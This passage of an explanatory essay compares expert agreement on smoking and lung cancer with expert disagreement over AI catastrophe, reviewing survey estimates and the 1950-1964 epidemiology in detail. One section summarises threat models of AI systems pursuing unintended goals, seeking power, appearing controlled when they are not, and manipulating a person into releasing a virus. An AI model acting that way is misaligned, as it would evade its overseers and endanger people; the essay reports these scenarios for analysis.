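# Expert agreement on tobacco and asbestos, and expert disagreement on AI catastrophe

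## The comparison and the ideas it depends on

Experts on a hazard sometimes reach near-complete agreement, as they have on tobacco and asbestos. Experts still disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. In January 1964 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General, released a report in which ten scientists concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. *Smoking*, an article in Time magazine, called it "the unanimous report of an impartial committee". Two years earlier, the Royal College of Physicians in London had named smoking as a cause of lung cancer.

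AI researchers have not reached comparable agreement about AI catastrophe. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5%, but answers ranged from 0% to 100%, as Kauk (2026) points out in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

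The early-phase interpretation of this contrast is that today's disagreement about AI resembles early disputes over hazards that researchers later confirmed. For example, critics attacked the smoking studies through the 1950s. If this interpretation is right, opinion on AI should converge as evidence arrives.

According to the weak-evidence reading, researchers disagree about AI catastrophe because the evidence for it is of a weaker kind than the evidence on tobacco or asbestos was. Smoking researchers could count patients and deaths, and people who hold this view see no comparable evidence for an AI catastrophe.

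Both readings depend on expert consensus, which means agreement on a stated claim among the people qualified to judge it. Polls, the research literature or an official panel can show it. With AI, it is hard to say who is qualified. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, but warn that such people are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Some other studies therefore also survey superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions.

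### How researchers tie an exposure to a disease

Researchers could not test whether smoking causes cancer with a controlled experiment on people, because it would have meant exposing them for years to a possible carcinogen. They relied instead on animal experiments, autopsies, and observations of the habits and health of smokers and non-smokers.

A case-control study compares the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. For example, if forty guests fall ill after a wedding, a health inspector might ask them and forty guests who stayed well what they ate, and find that most of the sick guests had the chicken and few of the healthy ones did. The Surgeon General's committee had 29 such studies of lung cancer, which it called "retrospective." In all but one, according to the *Summaries and Conclusions* chapter of its report, cigarette smokers made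 up a larger share of the lung cancer patients than of the comparison group.

In a cohort study, researchers record exposure first and then follow people to see who falls ill. A running club could do this by noting in January which members stretch before a run and counting injuries until December. The committee had seven such studies, which it called "prospective", covering 1,123,000 men.

Relative risk is the rate of disease among people who were exposed divided by the rate among those who weren't. If 12 of every 100 runners who don't stretch get injured, compared with 4 of every 100 who do, the relative risk of injury for those who don't stretch is 12/4, or 3. A relative risk of 1 means the two rates are equal. The committee used the same ratio for deaths, adjusted for age, and got 10.8 for lung cancer in male cigarette smokers.

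A ratio of 3 does not show that stretching protects anyone. Perhaps the runners who skip it are mostly training for a marathon and run three times as far. Distance would then be a confounder, a third factor linked to both exposure and disease that could produce an association between them even if the exposure doesn't cause the disease. The club could check by comparing only runners who run similar distances, but that works only for confounders someone has thought of and measured.

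Latency is the time between first exposure and the appearance of disease. Sunburn appears within hours, while wrinkles from the same sun exposure take decades. When latency is long, people can be exposed to a hazard for years before the resulting deaths appear. American adults smoked an average of 54 cigarettes a year in 1900 and 1,485 in 1930, according to *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024), a history of the 1964 report by people who worked on it. Yet fewer than 3,000 Americans died of lung cancer in 1930, compared with 41,000 in 1962. The report's committee attributed part of that rise to better diagnosis and to changes in the population's size and age make-up, but had little doubt that lung cancer had really become more common.

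### What counts as an AI catastrophe

In an AI catastrophe, AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control over the future, or mass death. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, so an argument for extinction must also show how the survivors would die out. Some people who warn about AI mean extinction in this strict sense, while others mean something broader. Grace and colleagues asked for a single probability that covered both extinction and disempowerment.

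People who expect a catastrophe mostly describe two routes to it. The first is loss of control, in which developers build systems far more capable than any human, the systems pursue goals the developers didn't intend, and nobody can correct or stop them. Such a system might seek power, or appear to be under control when it is not. Accounts of how it would act on the physical world are more speculative. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much smarter system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. The second route is deliberate misuse, in which people direct the AI. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, from Gulf News, describes a scenario from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which attackers create new pathogens in a laboratory and spread them in several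 places at once. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that a design would help an attacker much. He told Scripps News that building a pathogen requires many steps done in the right order and conditions, and that a single error ruins the result.

The word "catastrophe" can also cover much less than this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study (a survey repeated over several rounds) of 272 experts. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. The examples of "catastrophic" were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, which need not involve any deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills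 more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or roughly 830 million people today. Its median expert gave a 10% probability of such an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030. Either study could fairly be summarized as "experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe", though the death tolls they use differ by a factor of about 800.

Much of the public argument uses a still looser measure called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, often given without a date or a definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists values from well-known people that range from under 0.01% to 99.9%, and warns that "doom" may mean extinction to one person and permanent disempowerment to another.

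The time frame of an estimate matters as much as its definitions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several recent estimates of the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic gave more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's and Irving's estimates may be compatible, because a steady 10% chance per decade adds up to about 50% over 66 years. Williams's figure is much harder to reconcile with the other two, although his condition could explain some of the difference.

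Experts disagree even when they are asked about the same outcome and the same date. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, as Omni reports in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little is known to give any estimate.

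Some surveys ask the question about a particular level of technology. Grace and colleagues use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes any advantage that comes from being human, as in jury service, and covers what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. In one question, they ask respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and then say how good or bad the long-run results will be. Because of that assumption, an answer can differ from the respondent's p(doom). A researcher who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in answer to this question, but sees only an even chance that HLMI will ever be built and no danger from lesser systems, would have a p(doom) of 5%.

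### Four claims behind "the experts agree"

People who say that experts agree about a hazard may mean that they agree on whether two things are associated, whether one causes the other, how large the harm is, or how people should respond. Experts can agree on one of these questions without agreeing on the next. Smoking is a good example because the US Surgeon General's 1964 advisory committee considered them separately.

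The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health wrote that the studies clearly established an association between cigarette smoking and substantially higher death rates. In *Criteria for Judgment*, it held that statistical methods alone cannot prove that an association is causal, and that deciding whether it is takes judgment. The ten members concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. They had less data for women, but it pointed the same way. They accepted that tobacco use is associated with cancer of the esophagus, but said the data were not enough to decide whether the association was causal.

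People outside the committee also accepted the first claim without the second. In December 1963 the American Medical Association ordered its own long-range study of smoking. According to *AMA Will Undertake Smoking-Health Study* (Tobacco: The International Weekly, 1963), the association's board accepted that the statistical relationships "cannot be ignored" but treated cause and effect as an open question.

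The committee members agreed that smoking contributes substantially to the overall death rate, but wrote that nobody could accurately estimate how many deaths it causes in the United States. Relative risk does not give that number because it doesn't measure how common a disease is. Male cigarette smokers died of coronary artery disease at only 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers, far below the ratio for lung cancer. But coronary disease kills so many people that it made up 45% of the excess deaths among smokers in the seven cohort studies, compared with 16% for lung cancer. The committee considered it unproven that smoking causes coronary deaths, but thought it more prudent for public health to assume that it does than to wait until no uncertainty remained.

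They said very little about remedies beyond judging the hazard serious enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action," because the officials and organizations that planned the study had reserved recommendations for a second phase. The argument then moved to warning labels. According to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, concluded after proceedings in March and June 1964 that cigarette advertisers had a responsibility to warn the public. In a letter to the FTC that February, quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, the American Medical Association had said that the dangers of excessive smoking were common knowledge and that labels were unlikely to do much good.

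The association had recently accepted a $10 million research grant from the tobacco industry, which is a reason to read its letter with suspicion. But the letter is a poor example of manufactured doubt, meaning uncertainty that an interested party promotes to make a scientific question look more open than it is, because the association accepted that the hazard was real and disputed the remedy. Congress required warnings on packages the following year.

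Writers on AI often fail to separate these claims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a broad consensus that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat that should be addressed. In support, it cites a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That statement is about what to do, and someone who puts the risk at 1% could sincerely sign it. The paper also cites a survey by Grace and colleagues on how likely the harm is, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI, and 62% gave a lower figure. The survey did find wide agreement on one kind of response, with 70% wanting society to give AI safety research more priority than it has now.

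Another difference is that the smoking committee was explaining harm that was already occurring, while a p(doom) is a forecast of an event that has not happened. By the time the committee wrote, 37,391 of the men in its seven cohort studies had died, and the researchers had their death certificates.

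## How agreement formed that smoking causes lung cancer, 1950 to 1964

Death certificates also gave people their first reason to worry about lung cancer. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reports that recorded deaths from the disease in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959), by the US Surgeon General at the time, reports a similar rise among white American men. Their age-adjusted death rate from lung cancer went from 3.8 per 100,000 in 1930 to 31.0 in 1956, while their death rate from stomach cancer fell.

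The official bodies that had blamed cigarettes by 1964 relied on a series of studies, most of which answered an objection to earlier ones. On the early-phase reading, these years are a precedent for AI, so it matters what researchers knew at each point and what they still had good reason to doubt.

### Whether the rise was real

Many doctors at first thought that recorded lung cancer deaths were rising only because diagnosis had improved. Around 1900 the medical literature contained about 140 known cases, according to Proctor's *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*. A doctor who never expected to see one could easily have written tuberculosis or pneumonia on the death certificate.

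Percy Stocks, who worked on Britain's national death statistics, tested whether better diagnosis explained the rise in recorded lung cancer deaths. Cities had the best diagnostic facilities, so if it did, recorded deaths should have climbed faster there than in the countryside. They had climbed just as fast in country districts over the previous 20 years. Doll and Hill added that the numbers had kept growing even in the previous five years, both nationally and in teaching hospitals. They accepted that better diagnosis explained part of the rise, but not all of it.

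Kinlen (2005), in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*, credits Stocks and the cancer researcher Ernest Kennaway with overcoming the common view that the rise was an illusion. After a conference in February 1947, the Medical Research Council, which runs publicly funded medical research in Britain, agreed to pay for a large statistical study. Austin Bradford Hill, a professor of medical statistics, recruited the physician Richard Doll to work on it. Doll had impressed Hill with how completely he traced the men in an earlier survey of ulcers.

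If the rise was real, something that causes lung cancer had presumably become more common. From the 1920s onward, doctors suggested dust from newly tarred roads, industrial fumes, poison gas from the First World War, the influenza pandemic of 1918–1919, and smoking. Air pollution outlasted the other alternatives to smoking as an explanation. In 1948 trapped smog killed at least 20 people in the steel town of Donora, Pennsylvania, and *The other Surgeon General's report* (Parascandola, 2020) describes how the episode made Americans take air pollution seriously as a health threat. Paul Kotin, a pathologist who painted extracts of Los Angeles air onto mice, said in 1954 that air pollution might be up to 20,000 times more carcinogenic than cigarette smoke.

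Traffic and cigarette smoking had grown over the same decades, so national trends could not separate their effects. Researchers had to compare individuals, and researchers in Germany had already done so twice. In 1939 Franz Hermann Müller, at a hospital in Cologne, compared 86 men with lung cancer with 86 healthy men of similar ages. Three of the patients were non-smokers, compared with 14 of the healthy men, and 56 of the patients smoked heavily, compared with 31 of the healthy men. In 1943 Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger at the University of Jena published a study comparing 93 men who had died of lung cancer with 270 living men from the city. About 3% of the dead men had been non-smokers, compared with 16% of the living men.

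Both studies were small and relied on relatives to say how much the dead men had smoked. They appeared in a German cancer journal, the *Zeitschrift für Krebsforschung*. Doll and Hill summarized Müller's results in 1950 but didn't mention the Jena study. Burney cited both studies in 1959, but by then much larger studies had found the same pattern.

### The case-control studies of 1950

Researchers published five studies of smoking and lung cancer in 1950. In May, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported on 684 confirmed cases from hospitals in many American cities, having collected most of the smoking histories by interview. Among the 605 men with the most common types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of male patients of similar ages who were in hospital for other reasons. Of the men with lung cancer, 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19.1%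 of the other patients.

Doll and Hill's paper followed in September. Twenty London hospitals had agreed to notify them of patients admitted with cancer of the lung, stomach or bowel. One of four almoners (hospital social workers) then interviewed each patient using a fixed list of questions. For every lung cancer patient, she also interviewed a patient without cancer in the same hospital, of the same sex and five-year age group. Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. Without such a minimum, they wrote, even a woman who smoked one cigarette a year after her Christmas dinner would count as a smoker.

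They ended up with 709 lung cancer patients and 709 controls. The results for the men were as follows.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 | 649 |
| Men with other diseases | 622 | 27 | 649 |

In this table, the odds that a lung cancer patient had smoked were 647 to 2, or 323.5. For the other patients they were 622 to 27, or about 23. Dividing 323.5 by 23 gives an odds ratio of about 14. Doll and Hill had chosen to interview equal numbers of men with and without lung cancer, so the table can't show what share of smokers get the disease or give the relative risk directly.

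For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. The relative risk is

(smokers with the disease ÷ all smokers) ÷ (non-smokers with the disease ÷ all non-smokers),

which can be rearranged as

(smokers with the disease ÷ non-smokers with the disease) ÷ (all smokers ÷ all non-smokers).

The data on the patients give the first bracket, and the data on the controls give an estimate of the second, provided that the controls smoke about as much as everybody else. So the table suggests that men who smoked were roughly 14 times as likely to get lung cancer as men who didn't.

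The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on only two non-smokers with lung cancer. If there had been four, the ratio would have been about 7. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap as large as the one in the table, but nearly every man in the study had smoked at some time, so there were few non-smokers to compare with the smokers.

The amounts people smoked were more informative. Among the men who smoked, 26.0% of the lung cancer patients had most recently smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls. Doll and Hill used the patients without lung cancer who lived in Greater London to estimate how much Londoners smoked. On that basis, people who smoked about 3 cigarettes a day had 6 times the risk of non-smokers, rising to 19 times for 10 a day, 26 times for 20, and 49 times for 35. They called the assumptions behind these numbers speculative, but the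 risk rose with every step in the amount smoked.

#### Recall and selection

A case-control study starts with people who are already ill, so its results can be biased by what patients remember and by how interviewers question them. A man with lung disease may blame his cigarettes and remember smoking more than he did, while a man with a broken leg has no such reason to misremember. An interviewer who suspects tobacco may also press the lung patients harder. Doll and Hill had hoped to keep the interviewers, who were hospital almoners, from knowing which cancer a patient had, but this proved impractical. The almoners knew the site of the cancer in all but 61 of 1,732 interviews with presumed cancer patients.

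The other is biased selection. If the way the controls were selected favored people who smoked less than the general population, the lung patients would look like unusually heavy smokers. Missing patients can also bias the sample. Doll and Hill could not interview 408 of the cancer patients they should have seen, mostly because the patients had gone home, were too ill or had died.

Doll and Hill's best check for interviewer bias used 209 patients whom the almoners had interviewed in the belief that they had lung cancer, but who turned out not to have it. If the almoners had been overstating how much lung cancer patients smoked, they would have done the same for these people. Instead, 35 of the 209 were non-smokers, very close to the 37 that Doll and Hill expected from the habits of other patients without lung cancer. Patients with other chest diseases didn't report unusual amounts of smoking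 either, so it is unlikely that having a chest disease led people to exaggerate.

If smoke causes lung cancer, inhaling it should raise the risk, but in Doll and Hill's study 61.6% of the lung cancer patients who smoked said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the other smokers. Doll and Hill reported this as an anomaly and said it was more reasonable to accept it and wait for better knowledge of smoke particles than to explain it away. Four later studies of men, however, found that lung cancer patients were more likely to inhale.

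Doll and Hill then asked whether anything other than smoking causing cancer could explain the association. Cancer could not have caused the smoking, because the patients had started smoking long before they had symptoms. They could not think of a common cause that would make people smoke and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later. They concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing lung cancer. By 1952 they had doubled the study to 1,465 patients with lung cancer and the same number of controls. Simon reviewed the enlarged study in *A Study of the Aetiology of Carcinoma of the Lung* and found that it confirmed the earlier result. She also noted that Doll and Hill did not think smoking could wholly explain why lung cancer was more common in towns.

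The checks were good, and in hindsight they were enough. But a reader in 1952 could still reasonably worry, because every study so far had started with sick people and asked about the past. If that design was flawed, repeating it in another hospital would not remove the flaw.

### The cohort studies

A cohort study avoids biased recall because people describe their smoking before anyone knows who will fall ill. It also needs no separate control group, because non-smokers in the same study serve as the comparison.

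Doll and Hill chose to study doctors, and published their preliminary report, *The mortality of doctors in relation to their smoking habits*, in June 1954. Their second report, in 1956, covered the first four and a half years of what Burney describes as a continuing study of 40,701 British doctors. Among the men aged 35 and over, 1,714 had died, 84 of them from lung cancer. The yearly death rate from lung cancer, adjusted for age, was 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for those who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. The heavy smokers therefore died of lung cancer at about 24 times the rate of non-smokers, and those who had kept up that amount since the study began died of it at nearly 40 times the rate.

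Even heavy smokers, at 166 per 100,000, had a risk of only about 1 in 600 each year. A doctor could treat smokers for decades and never notice a pattern, which is one reason the researchers needed to study so many people.

E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn ran a larger study for the American Cancer Society, of 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69. They published first results in 1954 and fuller ones in 1958, after following the men for 44 months. By then 448 of the men had died of lung cancer. Of the 32,392 who had never smoked, 15 died of it, a rate of 12.8 per 100,000 a year. Of the 63,332 who had smoked only cigarettes, 249 died of it, a rate of 127.2, or about 10 times as high.

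Hammond and Horn also checked whether the dead men had really had lung cancer. They picked out the cases that doctors had confirmed by examining tissue, and analyzed adenocarcinoma separately because it seemed less closely tied to smoking. If misdiagnosis had created the association with smoking, the association should have been weaker among the confirmed cases, but it was stronger. Excluding adenocarcinoma, the death rate from confirmed lung cancer was 3.4 per 100,000 for men who had never smoked and 217.3 for men who smoked two packs or more a day, a ratio of 64. The ratio should be treated with some caution because only four of the never-smokers had a confirmed cancer of this kind, but there is no sign here that misdiagnosis was responsible for the association.

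Comparing men who still smoked with men who had quit gave another test of whether smoking caused the cancer. Among men who had smoked less than a pack a day, the rate of confirmed cancer was 57.6 for those still smoking and 8.3 for those who had stopped at least ten years earlier. Among men who had smoked a pack or more, the rates were about 157 and 60.5. Doll and Hill saw a similar decline among the doctors. A lower rate after quitting would be expected if smoking caused the cancer, and is harder to explain if smokers were born more likely to get it. However, the men had decided for themselves whether to stop, so quitters might have differed from other smokers in ways that nobody measured.

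Harold Dorn of the National Cancer Institute followed 249,000 holders of US government life insurance and also found that regular cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at about 10 times the rate of non-smokers. The result had now held among British doctors, American men in late middle age, and the insurance holders. Critics such as the statistician Joseph Berkson pointed out that none of these groups was a random sample of the population. But it would be odd for three groups chosen in different ways to be biased in the same way, and for that bias to grow with the number of cigarettes smoked.

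The cohort studies also produced larger ratios than the case-control studies. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, pooled 24 of the case-control studies available by 1964 and got an odds ratio of 5.4, about half the committee's figure of 10.8 from the cohorts. They did not adjust for age or confounders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Part of the gap may also come from the controls, many of whom were hospital patients. If smoking had helped put some of them in hospital, they would have smoked more than the public, and this selection bias would have made the effect on lung cancer look too small.

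The figures also let researchers separate the effect of smoking from that of air pollution, a possible confounder because city dwellers may both smoke more and breathe dirtier air. Burney reported that non-smokers had less lung cancer in every controlled study, whether researchers looked at city or countryside, at different industrial occupations, or at men and women separately. He thought pollution probably added to the risk, but it could not explain why smokers had so much more lung cancer than their non-smoking neighbours.

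### Evidence from animals, cells and chemistry

People in cohort studies still choose whether to smoke, so some third factor could lead a person both to smoke and to develop cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that this factor might be inherited. Animal experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses which animals to expose. In 1931 the Argentine physician Angel Roffo produced tumours in rabbits by smearing condensed tobacco smoke on their skin. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger painted cigarette tar onto the shaved backs of mice, and the mice developed tumours. Other laboratories confirmed the result.

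*Life* gave the mouse experiment several pages, and the share prices of American cigarette makers fell sharply. The experiment was strong evidence that the tar contains something that can cause cancer. It was weaker evidence about smokers, because they inhale smoke, whereas the mice had concentrated tar painted on their backs. Researchers could not get animals that breathed smoke to develop the same lung tumours as people. Five years of exposing mice, rats and hamsters to strong cigarette smoke did not cause a lung tumour, which R. D. Passey described in 1958 as "a striking negative result". Others found inflammation and abnormal cell growth in mice that had breathed smoke, and wart-like growths in dogs whose airways they had treated with tar. Burney judged the experiments inconclusive as a whole, and said nobody could yet tell whether the failures came from the methods or were a true negative.

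Autopsies could fill some of the gap left by the mouse experiments, because they provided evidence from human lungs. Oscar Auerbach and colleagues examined about 25,000 sections of airway tissue from 117 people who had died. The 16 non-smokers had the fewest abnormal cells. The 20 people who had smoked less than a pack a day had more, and the 47 who had smoked more than a pack had more again. The 34 who had died of lung cancer, all smokers, had the most. Because the changes also appeared in smokers who had died of other causes, they looked like early steps toward cancer. But the smokers had chosen to smoke, so autopsies could not rule out an inherited tendency both to smoke and to develop cancer.

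Other work suggested why lung tumours grow where they do. Tiny hairs called cilia line the airways and sweep mucus and any dirt in it out of the lungs. Cigarette smoke stops the cilia moving. A. C. Hilding damaged patches of cilia in the airways of freshly killed calves, then put ink and smoke into the mucus and saw the particles collect at the damaged spots. He also reported that smokers' cilia were failing in the parts of the lung where cancers most often develop.

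That left the question of what in the smoke was responsible. In 1950 Doll and Hill said they did not know. Arsenic was the only carcinogen they could point to in tobacco smoke, and they wondered whether it came from insecticide sprayed on the crop, in which case the tobacco itself might be harmless. Over the next few years chemists showed that the smoke also contains benzpyrene, one of a family of compounds that form when organic material burns incompletely. Burney credits the first demonstration to a 1955 paper, while Proctor says that Roffo had identified such compounds years earlier. Benzpyrene also occurs in soot, which doctors had long known caused cancer of the scrotum in chimney sweeps, so people already had good reason to think that it causes cancer in humans.

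Chemists could not show that smokers receive a large enough dose, and Burney described the full sequence from smoke to tumour as theoretical. The case for causation still depended mainly on the studies of people. But the laboratory work made the causal explanation plausible, and anyone who preferred another explanation now had to account for the results from mice and autopsies as well as the death rates.

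### Official findings, 1957 to 1962

Official bodies moved more slowly than the researchers. In February 1954 the British health minister, Iain Macleod, accepted that smoking and lung cancer were connected but said the connection was not a simple one. Later that year the American Cancer Society's board agreed without dissent that the evidence showed an association. In January 1955 the US Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, said the evidence against cigarettes was insufficient because other factors, such as air pollution, might be involved.

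Official panels in both countries began to address causation in 1957, as results from the larger cohort studies arrived. The American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and two of the national health institutes had set up the American panel, the Study Group on Smoking and Health, the year before. Its members held six two-day conferences and appraised 16 studies from five countries. After considering air pollution as an alternative explanation, they concluded in June that the evidence "establishes beyond reasonable doubt" that smoking is a causative factor in the rise of epidermoid carcinoma, the type of lung cancer most closely linked to smoking. They also thought the evidence was good enough to start considering public health measures.

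Later that month, the Medical Research Council attributed a major part of the increase in lung cancer to smoking and called direct cause and effect "the most reasonable interpretation" of the evidence. It said that air pollution might cause some cases, but that nobody could yet define how many. According to Berridge (2007), in *Medicine and the Public*, a health minister then unambiguously supported what Doll and Hill had concluded in 1950. The government had taken seven years to accept that conclusion, and Berridge lists reasons that had little to do with the science, including tobacco's value to the Treasury and politicians' fear of telling voters to give up a popular habit.

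In his first statement, on 12 July 1957, Burney said the weight of the evidence was "increasingly pointing in one direction" and that excessive smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, but he gave no advice. A few weeks later, a radio interviewer asked Burney, who smoked a pipe, whether people should quit. Parascandola quotes his answer as "No, sir, I do not believe they should quit smoking."

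Burney had hardened his position by November 1959, after Hammond and Horn had published their fuller results and Dorn's results had become available. He now called smoking the "principal etiological factor" (the main cause) in the increase in lung cancer. He wrote that stopping helps even after long exposure, and that nobody had shown that any filter or treatment of tobacco materially reduced the danger. Unless someone could make tobacco safe, he thought, the best way for people to reduce their risk was not to smoke.

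Britain's doctors had been reluctant to speak to the public. In 1956 a physician, Francis Avery Jones, urged the Royal College of Physicians to issue a statement on smoking. Its president, Lord Brain, replied that every doctor must already know of Doll and Hill's work, and doubted whether giving the public advice "should be a function of the College". Brain's successor, Robert Platt, disagreed. In 1959 the college set up a committee on smoking and air pollution after lobbying by Charles Fletcher, a lung specialist and television presenter, and George Godber, the deputy chief medical officer, who was frustrated with his ministry.

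Berridge describes how Fletcher and Platt picked the committee's members informally through their professional networks. The committee's report, published early in 1962, named cigarette smoking as a cause of lung cancer and bronchitis, and said that smoking "probably contributes" to coronary heart disease. It added little to what the Medical Research Council had said about lung cancer five years before, but now an old and cautious professional body was speaking directly to the public, and American officials noticed.

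### The Surgeon General's committee of 1964

In June 1961 the American Cancer Society and three other health organizations wrote to President Kennedy asking for a commission on smoking. They thought the evidence already justified government action. Health officials in the new administration were reluctant, and replied that experts still disagreed about how much lung cancer was due to smoking. A year later, after the Royal College's report came out, Luther Terry announced that a committee of experts would review all the evidence, which some campaigners saw as another delay.

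They had a point, since two Surgeon General's statements and a joint study group had already addressed the question. But anyone who disliked those findings could say that the people behind them had made up their minds in advance, so Terry tried to choose a committee that nobody could accuse of this. In July 1962 he met with health organizations, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, which lobbied for the cigarette companies. They drew up a list of more than 150 scientists and physicians. Any organization at the meeting, including the Tobacco Institute, could strike off any name without giving a reason. They also removed anyone who had taken a public position on smoking and health, and Terry picked ten people from those who remained.

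This rule kept out the people who knew the studies best, including Hammond and Wynder. The ten members included a surgeon, a chemist, a pharmacologist and several pathologists and physicians, but only one epidemiologist and one statistician, although most of the evidence was epidemiological. But the industry could not easily complain about the members, because it had been free to reject them.

The committee first met in November 1962, at the National Library of Medicine near Washington, and worked in strict secrecy. It did no research of its own. Its members reviewed more than 7,000 scientific articles with help from more than 150 consultants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*.

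They judged the evidence by five criteria, which they set out in their report:

- Consistency means that different researchers, using different methods, keep finding the same association.
- Strength means that the relative risk is large.
- Specificity is how well the exposure predicts this particular disease, and the disease the exposure.
- Temporal relationship means that the exposure comes before the disease.
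- Coherence means that the association fits the other known facts, such as trends over time, the effect of larger doses, and biology.

Doctors needed a new way to judge whether smoking caused lung cancer because the older test for the cause of a disease did not work for smoking. Robert Koch's rules for infectious disease required a researcher to isolate a germ and then produce the disease with it in the laboratory. Lung cancer has no germ, it takes decades to appear, and some people get it without ever smoking.

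The evidence on lung cancer in men met some of the criteria much better than others. All seven cohort studies showed the association, with relative risks from 4.9 to 20.2. The risk rose with the amount smoked in almost every study that had adequate data. The committee also had a newer autopsy study of 402 men, in which the examiners did not know whose tissue they were looking at.

Specificity was hard to establish because smokers also died more often of many other diseases. Berkson had argued that this was reason to doubt the whole association. The committee answered that about 90% of lung cancer was associated with cigarette smoking, and that too few diseases had high ratios to cast serious doubt on causation. On timing, it wrote only that smoking early in life and cancer late in life seemed "at least superficially" to satisfy the requirement. It also acknowledged that experimenters had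 not yet caused lung cancer in animals with tobacco smoke, except possibly in dogs.

The members therefore did not require an association to meet every criterion. Parascandola and colleagues compared how the committee and a 1982 Surgeon General's panel judged four cancers. They found that strength and coherence seemed to count for most, and that neither panel called an association causal if the pooled odds ratio was below 3. In 1964 the committee concluded that smoking causes cancer of the lung and larynx in men. It did not conclude this for cancer of the bladder or esophagus, although six of the seven cohort studies pointed to a link with esophageal cancer. The 1982 panel accepted that smoking causes esophageal cancer. Scientists have since clearly linked smoking to all four cancers, so the 1964 committee was too cautious about the esophagus and bladder.

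It is harder to know how the ten members reached agreement, because no formal minutes survive in the National Archives and most accounts of their discussions are anecdotes. None of the members wrote a minority report.

Terry released the findings on 11 January 1964, a Saturday, to limit the effect on the stock market and get coverage in the Sunday papers. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Landmark 1964 Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health* reproduces some of the coverage, including a *Life* article headed "Verdict on Cigarets: Guilty as Charged". The committee estimated that the death rate was 70% higher for smokers than for non-smokers. Average smokers had 9 to 10 times the risk of lung cancer, and heavy smokers at least 20 times. The risk increased with the number of years a person smoked and fell after quitting. The committee also named smoking the most important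 cause of chronic bronchitis, and reported that women who smoked during pregnancy had lighter babies.

The lung cancer findings in the 1964 Surgeon General's report would not have surprised anyone who had read the cohort studies. Proctor calls the report "a kind of scientific anticlimax" and thinks the scientific case was closed by the end of the 1950s. The committee added a judgment from people with no stake in the earlier argument, using criteria that readers could check for themselves.

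The 1964 Surgeon General's report still treated a causal link between smoking and coronary heart disease as unproven, although the Royal College had said "probably" two years earlier. That caution fits the weight the committee gave to the strength of an association. The report also described smoking as a habituation, not an addiction. Scientists did not yet fully understand how nicotine acts, and they disagreed about what "addiction" should mean.

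## Who disputed the smoking evidence, and how they were answered

Years before the Surgeon General's committee met, critics had raised most of the objections it considered. The two most prominent critics were statisticians. Ronald Fisher, who was also a geneticist at Cambridge, had worked out much of the theory of how to design experiments. Joseph Berkson worked on medical statistics at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital. Both thought other researchers had mistaken an association for a cause. The cigarette companies also promoted doubt, although some of their scientists privately accepted the evidence.

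### Fisher's inherited factor

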